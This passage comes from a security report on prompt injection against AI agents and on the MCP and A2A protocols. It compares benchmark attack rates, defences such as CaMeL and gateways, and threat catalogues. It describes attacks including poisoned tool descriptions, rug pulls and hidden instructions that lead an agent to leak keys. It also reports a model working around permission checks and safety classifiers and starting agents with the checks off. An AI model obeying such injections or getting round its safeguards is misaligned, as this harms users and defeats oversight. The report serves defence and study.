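Detectors are weakest against text that looks ordinary, such as the EchoLeak email. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published filters.

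### How well the 2026 models resist

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it has turned the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. It was between 24% and 53% against most of the other models.

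The comparison between companies isn't quite even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection detectors but with classifiers that block other kinds of misuse. It apparently tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

The benchmark also changes. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports July attack success rates, with fifteen attempts, of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for Opus 5 had more than doubled. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

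The benchmark replays stored attacks, so Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that had practised on the scenarios. In the table, "safeguards" means detectors that inspect tool results. For the browser test, the term also covers a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
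| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |

The high coding figures come from attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the software passes it to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. These included every successful attack, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. But users get the combined system, and this safeguard made their agents easier to hijack.

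Anthropic considers these coding tests harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt. The browser test was less demanding because it used attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, which nobody had adapted to the new safeguards.

Results from one setting are weak evidence about another. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September, the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with the detectors on.

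Models have still become more resistant to injection. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker had a 17.8% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface in one attempt and a 78.6% chance within 200 attempts. The second figure equals 11 of 14 scenarios, compared with 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1, although the two tests may have used different attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Cheaper models have improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating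 a graphical interface.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in June and found that they used different tests. OpenAI, for example, relied on an internal evaluation of connectors for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when the attack came through the chat and more when it came through tools or outside content, the route that matters most for agents.

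### Why a 2% failure rate is still high

In the earlier coding test with detectors on, 2.05% of the attacker's attempts succeeded. With 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, that is about 164 successes in 8,000 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 2.05% chance, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^200 ≈ 98%

and the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The actual number was 18. The successes were concentrated in scenarios where the agent was weak, and in the other 22 it resisted all 200 attempts.

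So the simple formula overstates the danger here, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the scenarios. The formula also overstates the danger in the July results for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

An attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular victim can also spread attempts across many users. If an email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each assistant that reads it, sending it to a thousand people gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, a particular email may work on most copies of an assistant or on almost none, so a careful attacker would test it on their own copy first.

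### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), including Johann Rehberger, argue that making a single model more robust is useful but often insufficient. They propose instead to apply the methods of computer security to the whole system around the model. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

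Willison suggested in 2023 that an agent could use two models, one that calls tools and one that reads untrusted text. But an attacker could still make the reading model return a false value, such as the wrong email address, and the tool-calling model would use it. CaMeL adds a program that tracks where each value came from.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the travel itinerary to the colleague named in the trip notes.

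1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the notes, extracts the colleague's address, fetches the itinerary and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the notes and has to return it in a fixed format.
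4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes and records who can edit them. It labels the itinerary with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient already has access to the itinerary. If not, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. If the attacker replaces the colleague's address with their own, the reading model may well return the attacker's address, but the policy stops the email. Neither result depends on a model recognising the attack. The host also gets a record of which data influenced each tool call, which ordinary tool calls don't provide.

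On AgentDojo, the revised paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of user tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks are hard for CaMeL because the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. If a user writes "do whatever the email from my landlord asks", the planning model can't write the program without seeing the email, but showing it the email would expose it to any malicious instructions inside.

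CaMeL's guarantees cover actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the user reads, so a hostile review can still distort a summary of restaurant reviews. Someone also has to write correct policies for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds another weakness: Python's flexible features make programs hard to analyse before they run. It suggests using a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

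CaMeL has another limit when used with MCP. Its planning model is the one model it shields from outside text, but that model has to read tool descriptions to know what it can call, so a poisoned description reaches it. The interpreter would still check the resulting calls, and a good policy might stop the agent from sending a private key to a calculator tool. But a description that only leads the planner to choose the attacker's tool might not break any policy. Planted memories cause the same problem if the developer gives them to the planner as facts about the user.

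### Design patterns and fixed policies

Many agents don't need as much freedom as CaMeL allows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, and considers what useful agents developers can still build. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

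The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent built this way could open a refund form or show an order's status, so a hostile product review would never reach the model. In another pattern, the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text. An injection can then alter the content of an email but can't make the agent send a second one. A third pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a limited answer. If an agent screens a hundred CVs this way, an instruction hidden in one can affect the verdict on that CV but not on the others.

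These patterns suit jobs that a developer can define in advance. They are less useful for a coding agent, which has to read an error message and then decide what to try next.

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces rules on an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. A policy might let a banking agent read any transaction but pay only recipients on a list. Ordinary code checks each call, including its inputs, and blocks any call that breaks a rule. In the first version of the paper, hand-written policies cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%.

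Unlike CaMeL, a rule that checks only the call doesn't track where its values came from. If the banking policy permits payments to the user's landlord, an injection can still trigger one at the wrong time or for the wrong amount, unless another rule prevents it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes the same point about sandboxes, which limit the files and network connections a program can use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

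### User approval and its limits

When software can't tell whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. Approval works best for rare actions whose effects are easy to understand, such as paying a new recipient. It works badly if the dialog hides part of the input, as Cursor's did, or if the server does something extra afterwards, as postmark-mcp did.

Even an accurate approval dialog becomes less useful with repetition. Suppose a programmer's agent makes 300 tool calls a day, each of which needs approval, and one call in 10,000 is hostile. The programmer would see an attack about once a month, among thousands of harmless requests. People in that position tend to click "Allow" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Others turn the requests off.

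The usual remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, because most commands could do little harm there. In 2026 it went further and made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode combines the detectors on incoming text with a classifier that blocks tool calls flagged as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The layers inspect different things, but their failures may not be independent, since text that looks like a normal part of the job can get past a detector and also lead to a tool call that looks normal.

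CaMeL can also reduce the number of questions users face, because it needs their input only when data from an untrusted source would reach a sensitive action. Users could still face many questions if policies are strict and there are many outside sources.

### Gateways

A company with hundreds of agents can't rely on each developer to add these checks, but it can send all MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between the hosts and the servers and examines each call. The gateway can refuse unapproved servers, limit which tools each employee's agent may use, block changed tool definitions, and record calls for later investigation. It could also enforce Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session.

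A gateway can't determine whether the user or a stranger's text prompted a call unless the host passes on labels like CaMeL's, and MCP has no standard field for them. Signed tool definitions and AttestMCP's certificates identify the server but not the author of the text in its results.

A gateway also protects only the traffic that passes through it. A local server that the host starts over STDIO may bypass it, and an image address in the agent's answer does too. The gateway can't monitor what a remote server does after receiving a permitted call. It must also interpret each request exactly as the server does, so Akamai's warning about headers that contradict a request's body applies here.

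The system that checks an agent's actions must be out of the model's reach. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1's model, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks or started further agents with the checks turned off. Together with cases in which it worked around safety classifiers, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, but an injection could deliberately aim for the same result. A gateway on a separate machine is harder for an agent to turn off than a setting in a file it can edit.

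### Have better models pushed attackers towards protocols?

Researchers turned to MCP while prompt injection was still working well, and many of their attacks were prompt injections delivered by a new route. Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025, when models offered little resistance, and four months later MCPTox still found high attack success rates. This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that attackers turned to protocols because models had become harder to fool.

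The growth of the protocols explains more. Each new server could repeat old coding mistakes, such as the unsafe login address in mcp-remote, and each registry gave criminals another place to publish malicious packages. The people behind postmark-mcp and the malicious ClawHub skills used methods that had worked on other software for years, and their opportunity did not depend on models becoming harder to fool than GPT-3.

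Better models may yet change which methods attackers prefer. In the WebMCP tests, newer models gave little protection against attacks that exploited the protocol itself, so an attacker who expects to face the most resistant ones has a reason to look for flaws in the software around the models. But many agents run on less resistant models. In July 2026, poisoned tool descriptions still worked about half the time against Amazon Nova Pro, and the attack on Codex that October began with only instructions in a text file.

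## Weaknesses that recur across protocols

Defences built for one protocol will help with the next only if the same weaknesses recur. Six threat catalogues from 2025 and 2026 are not enough to establish which ones do, because their compilers used different methods and often drew on the same few experiments. A threat can therefore appear in several catalogues because of a single demonstration. A stricter test is whether separate sources have shown a weakness in at least two protocols, and six of eight likely candidates pass it.

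### What each catalogue counts as a threat

The 2025 survey by Ferrag and colleagues is the broadest. It groups more than thirty attack techniques under four headings: manipulated inputs, compromised models, attacks on systems and privacy, and protocol vulnerabilities. It covers almost anything that can harm an agent, including false medical claims planted in a model's training data.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, count missing or weak safeguards instead of attacks. They compare MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol whose agents negotiate how to communicate by exchanging documents that describe the rules. Their list has twelve gaps, such as weak identity checks when an agent joins and no protection against a return to an old, vulnerable version. Following a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, they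 gave each gap a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* from 1 to 3 in each protocol, and multiplied them:

*R* = *L* × *I*

A result of 6 or 9 means high risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 1 or 2 low.

*MCP-38* covers only MCP. It examines what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each point in the protocol, then compares the results with existing security frameworks. It drops threats for which it found no evidence of a successful attack and sorts the remaining 38 by the kind of remedy each needs.

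In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) collected attacks from 12 papers on MCP and four surveys of agent security, then merged the overlapping ones to get 23 attack vectors in seven categories. They also built a mathematical model of MCP, but they did not derive the list from it. In A2ABreak, by contrast, every finding had to be a sequence of steps that its model allowed.

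The remaining two catalogues are for people who run MCP systems. The OWASP MCP Top 10, from a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, describes ten ways a deployment can go wrong. In November 2026 it was still a beta version, and the project was gathering feedback on its coverage. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) sets out eight areas of concern and nine recommendations. It draws on the specification, existing software and known problems, but doesn't explain how the agency selected them. When the agency announced the guidance on 20 May, it warned that the problems are not isolated ones that developers can patch at a single interface (NSA, 2026).

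The totals partly reflect how finely each team divided the subject. MCP-38 counts a tool that changes after the user has approved it as one threat. Acharya and Gupta split it into three: a changed tool, a return to an older version, and a tool that gradually gains capabilities. Some entries are also out of date. MCP-38, Acharya and Gupta, and the NSA all discuss the theft of session IDs, which MCP removed in July 2026, although older servers still use them.

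### Marks, ratings and percentages

Ferrag and colleagues present a matrix of 14 attacks and four agent protocols (MCP, A2A, ANP and ACP). They mark seven attacks as applying to all four protocols: prompt injection, poisoning of the software supply chain and metadata, token theft, message interception, message replay, denial of service, and insecure configuration. All of these except prompt injection threaten almost any software that uses a network. The overlap is therefore evidence that agent protocols share the ordinary risks of the internet, but not that their designers repeated a particular mistake.

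The matrix also cites only the protocols, with no attacks as evidence for its marks. Its empty cells are no more reliable. For example, it lists credential theft through a proxy for MCP, ANP and ACP but not for A2A. Lotfi and colleagues later found that an agent in the middle of an A2A chain could collect the user's credentials.

None of the eight success rates in the survey's opening table measures an exploit of MCP, A2A or any other protocol, though Ferrag and colleagues present them as evidence of vulnerability to protocol exploits as well as manipulated input. The survey's section on MCP even includes backdoors hidden in a model's parameters, which would work equally well against a model with no MCP connection.

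Anbiaee and colleagues acknowledge that they based their ratings on specifications and expert judgement, because the protocols were too new for data on incidents. Several ratings rest on a doubtful reading of MCP. For one, they assume that agents share the whole context with tools, but according to MCP's architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. For another, they assume that a sandbox limits the damage from denial of service, but the protocol doesn't provide one. Their formula gives an unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score of 3. The twelve gaps do not include prompt injection, the weakness with the most evidence.

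In an experiment on MCP, an agent-like program had access to two servers, one honest and one malicious, that offered a payment tool under the same name. When the program chose the first match, the malicious tool ran in all 100 trials if its server came first and in none if it came second. When the program compared descriptions, it always chose the tool with added signs of trustworthiness. When the descriptions were identical and the program chose at random, the malicious tool ran in 52 of 100 trials.

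The researchers chose the selection rules, and these results follow almost directly from them, so they don't predict how often a commercial host would pick the wrong tool. But they show that MCP lets two servers use the same tool name and leaves the host to decide between them.

Percentages of threats "covered" are weaker evidence still. Acharya and Gupta report that no existing defence covers more than 34% of the threats on their list, while their own proposed design would cover 91% in theory. They wrote the list as well as the design, and the percentages count every threat equally, however often attackers use it. MCP-38 states that five security tools together cover at most 18 of its 38 threats, but its entries for the individual tools include only ten different threats.

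### How far the catalogues repeat one another

Four of the six catalogues cite Hou and colleagues' early survey of MCP, published in 2025. Anbiaee and colleagues also cite MCP-38. The NSA cites three pieces by Invariant Labs, along with the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Maloyan and Namiot. Acharya and Gupta set out to merge earlier lists, so an entry in their catalogue can't count as new support for the paper it came from.

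The borrowing is easiest to trace in *MCP-38*, which names the main sources for each threat. For 21 of the 38 threats, those sources include an OWASP list, though not the MCP Top 10. The compilers then check their coverage by mapping the 38 threats back to two OWASP lists, and report that all 20 categories have a match. This is a weak check because they took so many of the threats from OWASP. They also write that three of their threats, including the rug pull, have no OWASP equivalent, but their own mapping places all three in OWASP categories.

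The requirement for a demonstrated attack seems to have been less strict than it sounds. For four threats, including approval fatigue, the only main source is an OWASP list. The references also include a 2007 flaw in the handling of standard input and output, which predates MCP by 17 years.

Retelling a case can also change its facts. MCP-38, relying on an article from the software company Docker, describes the 2025 GitHub leak as a real incident in which attackers added malicious files to public repositories. In Invariant Labs' original account, researchers planted an issue, not a file, to demonstrate the attack. The NSA cites the original but attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", although GitHub's server was working as designed. A reader who found the case in both catalogues might think they confirmed a real theft, though nobody had reported one.

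Formal studies add more independent evidence because they start from the protocols' rules. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) supplements its models with 80 tests of software for MCP, A2A, ANP and two protocols abbreviated ACP. Its evidence is strongest for MCP, where five hostile texts passed through the developer kit unchanged. It tested A2A's kit but did not attack an A2A server, and it could only model a bridge between two protocols where no working one existed. Its protocols and method closely resemble those of AgentRFC, by Zheng and Zhang, so it is safer to treat the two papers as one line of evidence.

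### Do only two of OWASP's ten risks involve text?

Gorgiev and Sutton (2026) claim in *Mapping NSA’s MCP guidance to the OWASP MCP Top 10* that only two of OWASP's ten risks lie in the text an agent reads and acts on. They wrote the article for Equixly, a company that sells security testing of MCP servers. Dhamsania attributes the claim to the NSA's guidance, but the NSA document doesn't make it or cite the OWASP MCP Top 10.

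Gorgiev and Sutton's two weaknesses are tool poisoning and "intent flow subversion". The second is number six on the list, and OWASP's project page calls it "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads". Microsoft's *MCP06*, a guide to the same risk, also calls it "Intent Flow Subversion".

The division is less sharp in OWASP's descriptions, where text is the main subject of two risks and plays a part in at least three more. Under exposure of secrets, OWASP says attackers may retrieve tokens through prompt injection. Command injection includes commands that an agent builds from retrieved text. Over-sharing of context concerns the prompts and retrieved data that one user's agent may reveal to another.

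The risks also overlap within a single attack. In Microsoft's example, a developer asks an assistant how to replace the company's access keys. The assistant reads a documentation page with a hidden instruction and uploads the current keys to an attacker. This attack uses prompt injection to expose secrets.

Much of the list needs ordinary security work, as Gorgiev and Sutton say. A tampered package or a server without a login is dangerous even if the model never obeys hostile text. But MCP has had binding rules on tokens since 2025, even though authorisation as a whole is optional, so their claim that it places no built-in security constraints on the other eight risks is too strong.

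Their mapping between the two documents is also incomplete. It pairs no NSA recommendation with prompt injection, weak authentication or over-sharing of context, even though the NSA recommends checking tool output for indirect prompt injection and separating components into zones with different levels of trust.

### Eight candidates

The table's second column lists a protocol only if a demonstration, a test or an analysis of its rules provides evidence that it has the weakness; a mark in a catalogue alone isn't enough. The last column gives the most that a new binding rule could achieve if developers followed it.

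| Weakness | Protocols with evidence | Catalogues that name it | Effect of a protocol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data in one channel | MCP, A2A | All except Anbiaee and colleagues | Reduce |
| Self-declared identity or capability | MCP, A2A, ANP | All six | Remove most false identities; reduce false skills |
| Approval tied to a name, not to content | MCP | Anbiaee and colleagues, *MCP-38*, Acharya and Gupta, NSA | Reduce |
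| Authority widened or lost in delegation | MCP, A2A | All except OWASP | Reduce |
| Contexts, handles or memories without an owner | MCP, A2A | *MCP-38*, Acharya and Gupta, OWASP, NSA | Remove strangers' access, if callers log in; no effect on injected memories |
| One context shared by parties that distrust each other | MCP, A2A | All six | Reduce |
| Safeguards left optional | MCP, A2A, ACP | Anbiaee and colleagues, *MCP-38*, NSA | Remove the option; reduce the harm |
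| Missing audit records | MCP | *MCP-38*, OWASP, NSA | Reduce |

The catalogues often use broader or narrower terms than these, so the third column involves some judgement. For example, OWASP lists permissions that grow over time, but not those that grow as one agent delegates to another.

#### Instructions and data in one channel

Hostile tool descriptions can steer agents that use MCP, and LevelBlue's rogue Agent Card did the same in A2A. Both attacks work because a language model reads all its text as one sequence, which no protocol rule can change.

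A rule could still reduce the damage by requiring each piece of text to carry a label naming its author. The labels would help only if the host's code enforced them, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

#### Self-declared identity or capability

Verifying an agent's identity doesn't verify its claimed capabilities, so the two need different remedies. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, ANP's verifiable identities did not stop false descriptions of what agents could do. Anbiaee and colleagues rate ANP's identity checks as strong, but that rating doesn't cover agents' claims about their skills.

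A protocol could prevent most impersonation by requiring signatures from keys that the client has a separate reason to trust. An agent's skills are harder to prove, because attestation can show that someone tested the agent, but not that its operator will keep running the same software.

A simpler rule would work for tools with the same name. Each MCP client connects to one server, so the host can already trace every tool to its server. MCP could require the host to attach the server's identity to the tool's name and use both in every call. This would distinguish the two payment tools in the experiment, but the user would still need to know which server belonged to the bank's approved provider.

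#### Approval tied to a name, not to content

Rug pulls are well documented in MCP, both in tool definitions and in the launch commands that Cursor failed to recheck.

The evidence for A2A is weaker. This class of weakness probably recurs there, but nobody has yet shown it. Anbiaee and colleagues name rug pulls as a threat to A2A as well as MCP, but don't demonstrate an attack. The threat is plausible because an operator can change an agent's card or behaviour after a client has come to trust the agent. The closest finding by Lotfi and colleagues is a task that changes between a permission check and the action, but this results from simultaneous requests rather than an outdated approval.

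A protocol could make pinning compulsory, but this would only reduce the problem, because pinning can't detect new code behind an unchanged description.

#### Authority widened or lost in delegation

One group of researchers found that MCP proxies can mix up the applications they serve, and another found that A2A loses the original user's identity along a chain of agents. In both cases, a program acts without knowing whom it is acting for. The NSA describes a related risk, "unverified task propagation", in which components pass on a task without checking its origin, scope or intent.

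Rules such as MCP's consent requirement for proxies, or the changes that Lotfi and colleagues propose for A2A, can restore lost identity information and stop stolen credentials from working elsewhere, but they can't stop an agent from using its own permissions to carry out a stranger's request, as ServiceNow's agents did.

#### Contexts, handles or memories without an owner

A2A doesn't require agents to check who owns a context, and MCP's official Python kit had a similar fault with session IDs.

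A protocol could fix this class of weakness most completely. An ownership check, like the one MCP's guidance now sets out for handles, doesn't depend on how a model interprets text, though it works only if callers log in.

Memories are harder to protect. An ownership check would keep one customer's false records out of another customer's memory, but it wouldn't stop a hostile web page from planting a note through the user's own agent, because the software would correctly record the user as the owner.

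#### One context shared by parties that distrust each other

This class overlaps with the mixing of instructions and data, but a host has more control over it. Even if a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, the host can decide which parties' text the model reads together.

In MCP, Invariant Labs' arithmetic tool redirected emails that the agent sent through another server. The evidence from A2A is thinner, mainly a LevelBlue demonstration in which a host read competing agents' cards together and one agent's card won the task over a better-suited agent. Checking identities wouldn't solve this. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* finds, in its model of ANP combined with MCP, that a verified identity doesn't guarantee safe content.

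A protocol could require separate contexts for different parties. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, stricter isolation stopped more attacks but also left more tasks unfinished.

#### Safeguards left optional

MCP makes authorisation optional, and A2A makes signatures on Agent Cards optional. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* found leaks in a protocol it calls ACP when developers had not turned on strict checks.

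The NSA quotes MCP's documentation as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Although a document can't force anyone to write secure code, a binding rule lets clients refuse servers that break it and lets testers report the breach as a fault rather than a suggestion.

Some safeguards can reasonably be optional, since a server that publishes documentation for everyone needs no login. A better rule would make a safeguard compulsory for particular uses, such as access to private data. Lotfi and colleagues assume that every optional safeguard is on, so their definition of a vulnerability excludes weaknesses that arise when one is off. That assumption helps find gaps in a standard, but it leaves out a common reason real systems are insecure.

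#### Missing audit records

According to the NSA, MCP gives basic guidance on logging and leaves the details to developers, many of whom record very little or nothing. Zheng and Zhang report incomplete audit records as a recurrent gap in agent protocols, but no other source clearly shows the same gap outside MCP, so the evidence doesn't yet establish it as a weakness that recurs across protocols.

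A protocol could require a record of every call, including its inputs and the identity behind it. This would help investigators trace a leak and might reveal an attack while it was under way. It would do less to prevent the first theft, and a hostile server could falsify its records, so the host would need to keep its own.

A gateway is a convenient place for that copy. Dhamsania says Microsoft and the NSA agree that the answer is a layer in front of every server. The NSA itself is more cautious, and warns that security proxies designed for MCP are limited and still maturing. Detailed logs can also expose the passwords and tokens that pass through a call. OWASP lists protocol logs among the places where secrets leak, so a rule requiring full records would also have to specify what to leave out.
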